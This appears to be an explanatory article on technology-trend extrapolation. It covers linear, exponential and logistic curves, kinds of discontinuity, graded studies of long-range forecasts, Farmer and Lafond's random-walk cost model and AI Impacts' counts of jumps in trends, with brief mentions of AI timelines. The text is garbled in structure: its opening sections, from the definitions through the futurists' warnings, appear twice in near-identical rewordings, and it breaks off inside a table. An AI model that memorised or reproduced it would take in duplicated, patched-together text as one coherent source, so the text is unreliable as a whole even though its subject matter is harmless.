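# Extrapolating technology trends: forecasting errors, discontinuities and the timing of transformative change

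## What is blind extrapolation, and what is a discontinuity?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that applied this method to technologies from fighter jets to quantum computers, and noted that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, defines extrapolation as using only the history of the series itself. This makes the method easy to use, because the forecaster doesn't need a theory of why the quantity grows, but it also gives no warning when the reason for the growth goes away.

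Blind extrapolation means extending a trend without asking what drives it, what could stop it, or whether the curve has the right shape. Critics usually warn that trends break, citing the dot-com crash, in which internet shares collapsed from 2000 onwards, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a break is called a discontinuity, meaning a change far outside what the past trend implied.

The question matters most for forecasts of transformative change, meaning change on the scale of the industrial revolution. One of the two technologies most often named as possible causes is human-level machine intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the tasks people can do. Surveys and forecasters define it differently (some require that the machines also cost less than human workers, and some count only mental work), so two people can give different dates while expecting the same progress. Forecasters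 who extrapolate AI progress often use the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind to a computer. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Nobody has done this for a human, so forecasters have no past uploads to extrapolate from. They extrapolate what an upload would need, such as computing power and brain scanning, and then have to judge how much of each is enough.

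### Three curves through the same four points

Most extrapolations use one of three shapes. In the formulas below, y is the quantity, t is time in years, and a, b and L are constants that the forecaster estimates from the data.

- Linear: y = a + bt. The quantity grows by the same amount b every year.
- Exponential: y = a·e^(bt). The quantity grows by the same factor every year, and doubles yearly if b is about 0.693. The famous case is Moore's law. As Tsai and colleagues recount, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on leading chips had roughly doubled each year since 1959.
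- Logistic: y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt)). This is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling L. Growth is fastest when the quantity reaches half of L, and then it slows.

A logistic curve starts out exponential. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) notes that, as power technologies spread, the ceiling has almost no effect on the numbers while the technology is still rare.

A hypothetical quantity has the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years 0 to 3. One forecaster adds 4 each year, the size of the last step. Another assumes the doubling continues. A third starts from 1 with the same initial growth rate as the second but assumes a ceiling of 100 (L = 100, a = 99 and b = 0.693).

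| Curve | Values on the curve in years 0 to 3 | Year 10 | Reaches 90 in year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the last step | −4, 0, 4, 8 | 36 | 23.5 |
| Doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,024 | 6.5 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1, 1.98, 3.88, 7.48 | about 91 | 9.8 |

The straight line misses the first two points badly, and a careful forecaster would probably reject it. A line of best fit through all four points does no better, and it has a gentler slope that reaches 90 only in year 39. The other two curves are much harder to tell apart. Across the four points, they differ most in year 3, by about 7%, and real measurements of technology are often noisier than that, but by year 10 the curves differ by a factor of eleven.

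If the logistic forecaster is right, the doubling forecaster's date is 3.3 years too early and the straight-line forecaster's is 13.7 years too late. These gaps between the forecast and actual dates are timing errors, and they arise here without any shock or anyone misreading the data.

The third forecaster in the example is given the correct ceiling, which is not true in most real cases. With a ceiling of 1,000, the curve reaches 90 in year 6.6, almost as soon as doubling does. With a ceiling of 50 it never reaches 90, yet its first four values (1, 1.96, 3.77 and 7.02) nearly double each time. A review of the field, *Forecasting* (2020), describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random noise to measure how uncertain the constants are when the data cover only part of the curve. The review also warns that, whatever program does the fitting, the curve tends to flatten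 as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. It recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. So a forecaster who ignores ceilings will tend to give dates that are too early, while one who lets software find the ceiling may well give dates that are too late, or conclude that the event will never happen.

The forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is about, so someone in year 3 who asks about year 10 has a horizon of seven years. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. In one forecast that Tsai and colleagues summarise, the unit cost of solar modules falls by around 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 is still above the price in 2013. Giving a probability like this is much more useful than drawing a single line. But an interval calculated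 from one curve covers only the scatter around that curve, and in the invented example most of the risk is that the forecaster has picked the wrong curve.

### Who advises against it

Professional futurists often give warnings of this sort. In *Exploring the Future*, Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt (1992) listed six reasons why forecasts fail, which Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later restated. The first is straight-line extrapolation, which in Hines's paraphrase means to "assume today's trends continue into the future without any major shifts". The other five are unexamined assumptions, limited (or overestimated) expertise, lack of imagination, neglect of constraints and excessive optimism. In the article's abstract, however, Coates and Jarratt emphasize lack of imagination and unexamined assumptions, and add that pushing for consensus may mislead in times of rapid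 change. I think straight-line extrapolation is one case of an unexamined assumption.

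## What is blind extrapolation, and what is a discontinuity?

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method that fits a curve to past measurements of a quantity and extends it into the future. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that applied it to technologies from fighter jets to quantum computers, and noted that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, defines extrapolation narrowly as forecasting from the history of the series alone. A forecaster can therefore use the method without a theory of why the quantity grows, but gets no warning from it when the cause of that growth disappears.

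Blind extrapolation means extending a trend without asking what drives it, what could stop it, or whether the curve has the right shape. The usual warning is that trends break. Such a break is a discontinuity, a change far outside what the past trend implied. The usual examples are the dot-com crash, in which internet shares collapsed from 2000 onwards, and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The question matters most for forecasts of transformative change, meaning here change on the scale of the industrial revolution. One of the two technologies most often named as possible causes is human-level machine intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the tasks people can do. Surveys and forecasters define it differently (some also require that the machines cost less than human workers, and some count only mental work), so two people can give different dates without disagreeing. Forecasters who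 extrapolate AI progress often use the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind to a computer. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to behave like a particular brain. Nobody has done this for a human, so forecasters have no past trend in uploads to extrapolate. Instead, they extrapolate trends in what an upload would need, such as computing power and brain scanning, and then have to judge how much of each is enough.

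### Three curves through the same four points

Most extrapolations use one of three shapes. In the formulas below, y is the quantity, t is time in years, and a, b and L are constants that the forecaster estimates from the data.

- Linear: y = a + bt. The quantity grows by the same amount b every year.
- Exponential: y = a·e^(bt). The quantity grows by the same factor every year, and doubles yearly if b is about 0.693. The famous case is Moore's law. As Tsai and colleagues recount, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on leading chips had roughly doubled each year since 1959.
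- Logistic: y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt)). This is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling L. Growth is steepest when the quantity reaches half of L, and then it slows.

A logistic curve starts out exponential. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out that while a power technology is still rare, the ceiling on its spread has almost no effect on the adoption figures.

Suppose a quantity is 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years 0 to 3. One forecaster adds 4 each year, because that was the last yearly increase. Another assumes that the doubling continues. A third starts from 1 with the same initial growth rate but assumes a ceiling of 100 (L = 100, a = 99 and b = 0.693).

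| Curve | Values on the curve in years 0 to 3 | Year 10 | Reaches 90 in year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the last step | −4, 0, 4, 8 | 36 | 23.5 |
| Doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,024 | 6.5 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1, 1.98, 3.88, 7.48 | about 91 | 9.8 |

The straight line misses the first two points badly, and a careful forecaster would probably reject it. (A line of best fit through all four points has a gentler slope and reaches 90 only in year 39.) The other two curves are much harder to tell apart. Within the measured years, they differ most in year 3, by about 7%, and real measurements of technology are often noisier than that. By year 10 they differ by a factor of eleven.

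The timing error is the number of years between the forecast date and the actual one. If the logistic forecaster is right, the doubling forecaster is 3.3 years too early and the straight-line forecaster is 13.7 years too late, even though no shock has happened and nobody has misread the data.

Real cases are harder because nobody knows the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, the curve reaches 90 in year 6.6, almost as soon as doubling does. With a ceiling of 50, it never reaches 90, though its first four values (1, 1.96, 3.77 and 7.02) still look much like doubling. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to noisy simulated data to find out how uncertain the constants are when the data cover only part of the curve. The review also warns that, whatever program does the fitting, the fitted curve tends to flatten as early and as low as the procedure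 allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. Forecasters who ignore ceilings will therefore tend to give dates that are too early, while those who let software find the ceiling may well give dates that are too late or conclude that the event will never happen.

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Someone in year 3 who asks about year 10 has a horizon of seven years. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Tsai and colleagues summarise a forecast that the unit cost of solar modules would fall by around 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would still be above the price in 2013. Including that chance makes the forecast more useful than a single line, but an interval from one curve usually covers only the scatter around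 that curve. In the invented example, most of the risk comes from the choice between curves.

### Who advises against it

In *Exploring the Future* (1992), the American futurists Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt listed six reasons why forecasts fail. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later restated the list. The first reason is straight-line extrapolation, which in Hines's paraphrase means to "assume today's trends continue into the future without any major shifts". The other five are unexamined assumptions, limited (or overestimated) expertise, lack of imagination, neglect of constraints and excessive optimism. In the article's abstract, however, Coates and Jarratt blame lack of imagination and unexamined assumptions, and add that pushing for consensus may mislead in times of rapid change. Hines still wants futurists to consider continuity, and his own method routinely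 includes a baseline future alongside the alternatives.

The economist John Kay criticized this habit as "naive extrapolation" in a column published no later than January 2006, when *Naive extrapolation* (Nova, 2006) quoted it. He argued that people who extrapolate this way overestimate the pace of change in the short run and underestimate its scale in the long run. He thought it persuades audiences because a speaker can point to familiar examples, such as the Japanese car next door or the fast connection in the office, and illustrate the trend with a line through two points. But some of the trends in the column, such as the spread of mobile phones and fast connections, continued for years, so anyone who took the column as a reason to expect them to stop would have been wrong.

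John Vanston, who ran a technology-forecasting firm, offers a better test than "do not extrapolate" in his 2003 article *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results*. He holds that extrapolation is normally valid when the controlling factors are well defined and fairly constant, and of limited value when the forces behind the change are themselves changing. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a 2012 column in Communications of the ACM, argues that most trend analyses break down over longer periods because the trend eventually reaches a limit.

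*What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security think tank EUISS, cites a 1983 article's calculation that, at the pace of 1960 to 1980, American married women aged 25 to 44 would match married men's labour-force participation rate of 97.1% in only fifteen years. According to EUISS, the share of married women in work levelled off at 60% in the early 1990s. A share cannot pass 100%, so a straight-line forecast had to fail eventually, and asking what kept some women out of paid work might have suggested the level at which the rise would stop. But EUISS also complains that no futurist had foreseen women's move into the workforce in the first place; those earlier futurists had wrongly assumed that nothing would change.

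### Four kinds of discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, defines a discontinuity as one advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above the extrapolated trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the past rate. The definition appears in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level machine intelligence), and the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through an example. A measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new development then takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. This definition covers only upward breaks, but forecasters also have to worry about other kinds.

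A jump in level shifts the curve once without changing its growth rate. If the doubling quantity above jumps to 64 in year 4 instead of reaching 16, and then resumes doubling, it reaches every later milestone two years early.

A lasting change in growth rate shifts distant dates much more than a one-time jump does. If the same quantity quadruples every year after year 3, it passes one million at about year 11.5, instead of year 20 with plain doubling. Statisticians distinguish between the two kinds of change. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (2026) treats a break in level as a different structural object from a kink, where the line stays connected but its slope changes. With yearly data, though, a sudden step and a quick climb between two readings look identical. Forecasters have a harder problem while the change is happening, because one surprising reading could be a one-time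 jump or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts generally waited for two such surprises in a row before treating the faster pace as a new trend.

In a reversal from within, the process undoes its own growth. Vanston's example is e-commerce. Rising internet use in the 1990s drove a rapid expansion of online businesses, but they failed to make the expected profits and the expansion reversed. *Non-Linearities and Futures Thinking*, by the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures, reproduces the effect in a simulated bar with an overcrowding rule that feeds back on attendance. Over 100 weeks, attendance mostly appears to vary at random, but it collapses in weeks 58 and 96. A bartender watching week by week would have had great difficulty spotting the rule.

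An external shock is a discontinuity whose cause lies outside the process being forecast. *Rapid detection of fast innovation under the pressure of COVID-19* (2021) tested whether the rate at which technologies were recombining had a structural break, which is an unexpected change over time in the parameters of a statistical model. It found one between the end of 2019 and the beginning of 2020. The case for the pandemic as the cause rests mostly on timing, since developments inside a technology or increases in research funding usually take much longer to have a visible effect. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the break is in the last observation, so we cannot tell from the data whether the new level lasted.

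These kinds overlap because a jump is defined by its shape and a shock by its cause, so a shock can produce a jump. The distinction still matters because it affects what a forecaster can do. Someone who studied the bar closely enough could have found the overcrowding rule, but nobody could have predicted a virus by studying technologies. For shocks, the forecaster has to rely on base rates, meaning how often such events have happened in comparable past cases.

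### A break in one measure may be absent from another

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a sudden leap in technology, but whether they were one depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that explosive power per kilogram jumped by about 7,000 years of earlier progress. It finds no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though it calls that evidence weak. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and there are usually plenty of small ones to find, which would tend to make those measures move smoothly. If so, a forecaster can avoid some surprises by extrapolating the measures people care about most. Even simple machines have many possible measures. For the cotton gin, which takes the seeds out of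 cotton, AI Impacts lists cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning, the number of injuries and several more.

Whether progress looks smooth or discontinuous can also depend on the time scale. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined catalogue records for about 1.74 million electronic components. They point out that a long-run growth rate is the same whether the gains came steadily or in a few bursts. In the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, most episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. Progress that moves in steps on a yearly chart could look smooth on a chart with one point per decade.

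It is also ambiguous whether the industrial revolution, the benchmark for transformative change, was a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The industrial revolution continues that curve, but anyone extrapolating from the slow growth of the preceding millennia would not have expected it. AI Impacts makes a similar point about an intelligence explosion, the hypothetical process in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. It would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, the people living through it could hardly tell it from one.

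## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

Researchers who graded technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead have reported success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what they counted as a success. Some asked only whether a technology existed by the deadline, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it arrived close to the forecast date.

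### Whether the technology arrived by the deadline

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight judges grade the list. They rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining.

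About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while in each of the other eight fields at most half were. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily, and its costs falling, in 1967. If so, their forecasts were most accurate where they had a trend to extrapolate.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser concludes that they probably didn't mean this loosely, because their book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They put those at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought the 100 main forecasts were more than 83% likely.

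Forecasts of military technology seem to have been more accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. The average grade was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies were more accurate. Those about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

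Despite that average, a reader in 2000 could not necessarily have trusted the five sources, because some of the 81 forecasts contradicted each other. One was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another was that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy an opposing aircraft. The study appeared two years before the forecasts fell due, so its grades could have made the forecasters look less accurate than they were.

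Kott and Perconti also describe a smaller study of mental health care. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur and that nine others would not. By 2011 they had been right about 13 of the 18 (72%), though someone tossing a coin would get nine right on average and 13 or more about one time in twenty.

Grading forecasts by whether they came true by their deadline doesn't detect those that predicted a technology too late. If a forecaster in 1991 expected a weapon by 2020 and an army had it by 1993, the forecast counts as correct. This method also leaves out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may be as badly off as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes.

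An individual futurist's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who does the grading. Supporters of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for extrapolating exponential trends, credit him with 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86%, counting 12 that were off by a year or two. An independent reader who graded the list behind that claim put the figure at 7%. With no agreed rule for what counts as correct, neither number is very informative, but some individual predictions are easy to check. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. It actually rose by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up, which could not continue indefinitely. By 2016 he expected the change by 2029, 18 years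 later than he had first predicted.

### Whether it arrived on time

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the forecast year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was therefore correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons.

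Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, later applied the same rule to long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on population, the economy and other subjects as well as technology. Her team could verify 435 of them, of which 35% had succeeded. The success rate did not fall for longer-range forecasts. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

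The 30% rule makes this less surprising, because a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still pass. But the rule doesn't explain the difference from Fye and colleagues' result, since they used it too and got 14%. The wider range of subjects doesn't explain it either, since 37% of the technology forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded. The choice of documents may explain it, because Open Philanthropy picked them partly for their analytical rigor, so their forecasts are probably not typical.

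Both studies found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, which is important evidence against the view that forecasters are always too optimistic. But this balance holds only for events that eventually happened, because an event that has never happened has no timing error. Mullins counted forecasts of such events as failures in her success rates but could not include them in her average timing error. The finding therefore offers little reassurance to someone forecasting a technology that may turn out to be impossible or centuries away.

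### Forecasts with probabilities attached

A forecast given as a probability can be partly right, and the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last of the 25-year questions closed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The forecasts are political, though acquiring a nuclear weapon is partly a technical achievement.

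A low Brier score is easy to get when events are rare. Five of the 42 questions with a 25-year horizon had the answer "yes", because India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers during the period and two of them were on both lists. A person who answered zero to all 42 would have scored 0.12 without knowing anything about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compared the forecasters with a rule that always predicts no change and with one that always gives the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time.

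Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both rules by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. Their error scores averaged 0.034 over all horizons, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. Specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters (0.097 against 0.092), and errors on border questions grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation. Forecasters expected too many new nuclear powers and too few border changes, so they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate change.

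The samples were small. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists. In addition, 65% of answers were zero, partly because the answer scale went up in steps of 0.1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, measures how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 25-year proliferation questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The article attributes these scores to a mix of easy questions and unusually good forecasters. Still, this is better evidence than a list of predicted inventions, because it includes probabilities and a fair comparison.

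### Why these records teach less than they seem to

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasting exercises that could show how far ahead people can usefully forecast. He concluded, for seven reasons, that he could learn little from them.

1. Forecasters often word long-range forecasts too vaguely to grade. This weakens Albright's study, in which judges had to rate forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". It also weakens Kott and Perconti's, because their graders had to guess which features the forecaster had in mind. Mullins's team needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation for 41% of the forecasts they verified.
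2. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess. One forecast from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources her team found disagreed, and one of them counted people from 15.
3. Forecasters rarely state how confident they are. Kott and Perconti made this worse by deleting the qualifications in their sources, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". The problem also affects the studies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins, who counted each forecast as a success or a failure. Tetlock's data don't have this problem.
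4. Most studies have no simple method to compare the forecasters with. Albright and Kott and Perconti offer none, so their scores might reflect easy forecasts. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared their forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser does not find their version of it convincing.
5. Forecasters had little reason to be accurate, because usually nobody planned to check. This applies to nearly every study here. Kahn and Wiener even wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and Tetlock's forecasters answered anonymously and in a hurry.
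6. Few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others. Albright and Kott and Perconti both found that information technology was easier to forecast, but neither study can establish the cause. The same objection applies to comparisons of forecasting methods, including Mullins's.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts that people need now. Muehlhauser was thinking of his employer's grants, but forecasts of transformative change are probably even further from the historical samples. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that rarely change, and Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

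The best-supported finding is that forecasts about computing and information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright found this, as did Kott and Perconti, using different forecasts and different graders. Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robotics. Without a baseline, though, people may just have made safer predictions about computers.

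### A technology's cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoided most of these problems by making the forecasts themselves. They collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar modules, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. They then went back to each year in the records and forecast a specific cost for each later year from the data up to that point, a method known as hindcasting. Using only the five most recent yearly changes each time, they could make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

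Their model works with y, the natural logarithm of cost, so that a constant percentage fall becomes a straight line:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for each year ahead. A forecaster using a fitted trend line would instead expect the cost to return to the line after a shock.

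To estimate μ from m yearly changes, the forecaster subtracts the first log cost from the last and divides by m. The forecast for τ years ahead can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks keep arriving, and each year adds K² to the variance of the error, which makes K²τ in total. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and this mistake repeats every year, so it contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

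variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Misjudging the trend and future shocks contribute equally to the variance of the forecast error when the horizon is as long as the data record. With ten years of data and a 30-year horizon, misjudging the trend contributes three times as much variance as future shocks.

With K = 0.15, the value for solar modules, and m = 10, the variance at ten years is 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45, so the standard deviation is 0.67. Since y is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^0.67, or about 2. The actual cost has roughly a one-in-three chance of being less than half or more than double the forecast. At 20 years the standard deviation is 1.16, a factor of 3.2.

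Even these ranges are too narrow, for two reasons. First, the forecaster also has to estimate K. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which adds 29% when m is 10. Second, shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next. In the hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model predicted, and Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs the following year. This assumption alone, without the allowance for estimating K, raises the factors in the example from 2 and 3.2 to about 2.4 and 4.7.

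Dividing an error in log cost by the yearly trend converts it into a timing error. If log cost falls by 0.35 a year, so that cost halves every two years, the ten-year error of 0.67 is a timing error of about 2 years. If it falls by 0.07 a year, so that cost halves once a decade, the timing error is nearly 10 years. This suggests that dates are much easier to forecast for fast-moving technologies.

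But fast-moving technologies are also noisier. In the line Farmer and Lafond fitted to their data, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. That gives K = 0.29 for the fast technology in the example and 0.07 for the slow one. The timing errors are then about 3.7 years for the fast technology and 4.7 for the slow one, so most of the fast technology's advantage disappears. Individual technologies vary around that line. The same simple formula gives timing errors of about 2 years for transistors, nearly 4 for computer memory chips and almost 7 for solar modules.

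The errors measured in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts include the effect of breaks in trends, because several of the 53 cost records contain clear breaks that were neither removed nor modeled separately. The errors still grew with the horizon at about the rate the model predicted. Forecasts based on longer records (up to 16 years) were also more accurate, which would be surprising if trends changed so often that old data became misleading. At horizons up to 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency to forecast too early or too late. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data.

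The test still involves some hindsight. It includes only technologies whose costs fell over the whole record, which a forecaster at the start could not have identified. The 13 technologies it excluded include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The paper reports that its basic results don't depend much on which data are included, but a sample of technologies that improved cannot show whether a new technology will improve at all.

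Wright's law, another way to extrapolate, predicts that cost falls with cumulative production rather than with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares it with the time-based method and finds that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence for a forecast than it might seem.

### Extrapolation against expert opinion

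Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. Mullins's results by method look even worse for experts. (The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

| Method | Verified forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
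| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The gap between 48% for quantitative forecasts and 16% for expert forecasts is probably misleading. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Some of that report's forecasts are very odd, such as the prediction that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, when the bazooka had existed since 1942. The quantitative forecasts come from three documents with very different results: 68% for a NASA report on space, 43% for a United Nations study of urban population and 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture. The NASA report's forecasts also most often needed a moderate amount of interpretation. With so few documents, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effects of the subject and the people who wrote the report.

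The case for distrusting experts is stronger when they forecast particular costs. Farmer and Lafond cite US forecasts of nuclear power costs, which were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Such a persistent error in one direction suggests that the forecasters had a stake in the answer or were copying one another. Extrapolating from the actual costs would at least have correctly predicted that they would rise.

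Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is plausible, but combining the two doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Mullins cites an earlier study in which experts reviewed and adjusted quantitative forecasts and made them less accurate.

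When a cost or capability has a long, consistent record, the evidence favors extrapolating from it over asking experts for a number, provided that the forecaster gives a realistic prediction interval. The advice to distrust extrapolation is therefore too broad. Trends do sometimes break, but that is a reason to rely on judgment instead only if someone can anticipate the breaks well enough to improve on a wide interval, and none of these studies shows that anyone can.

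Even an accurate trend forecast cannot date an event such as the first mind upload unless we also know how much computing power the event needs. If two experts' estimates of that requirement differ by a factor of ten, their dates will differ by nearly 7 years if the trend moves by 0.35 a year on a natural-log scale, and by about 33 years if it moves by 0.07.

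## How often do technology trends jump or change speed?

Jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress are rare but do happen. The main evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found ten events that clearly pushed at least one measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump, and on average about 14% of a trend's progress came from these jumps. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to have jumped.

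### Counting jumps in years of progress

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the progress would have taken at the past rate, minus the years it actually took. In its example, a measure went from 600 to 800 in five years, which would have taken 100 years at the past rate, so the jump was 95 years. Under this method, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once shows no jump.

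A jump counts as large if it is worth at least 100 years, so the example falls just short. The researchers also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. They needed this test for cases like Columbus's second voyage, which was so much faster than his first that it made a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts attributes this to chance, a more experienced crew and the fact that Columbus was aiming for the place he reached the second time.

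| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Any jump of more than 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Large | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Robust | 20 | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

Of the 39 large jumps, 25 failed the robustness test. The 14 that passed came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several measures.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
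|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
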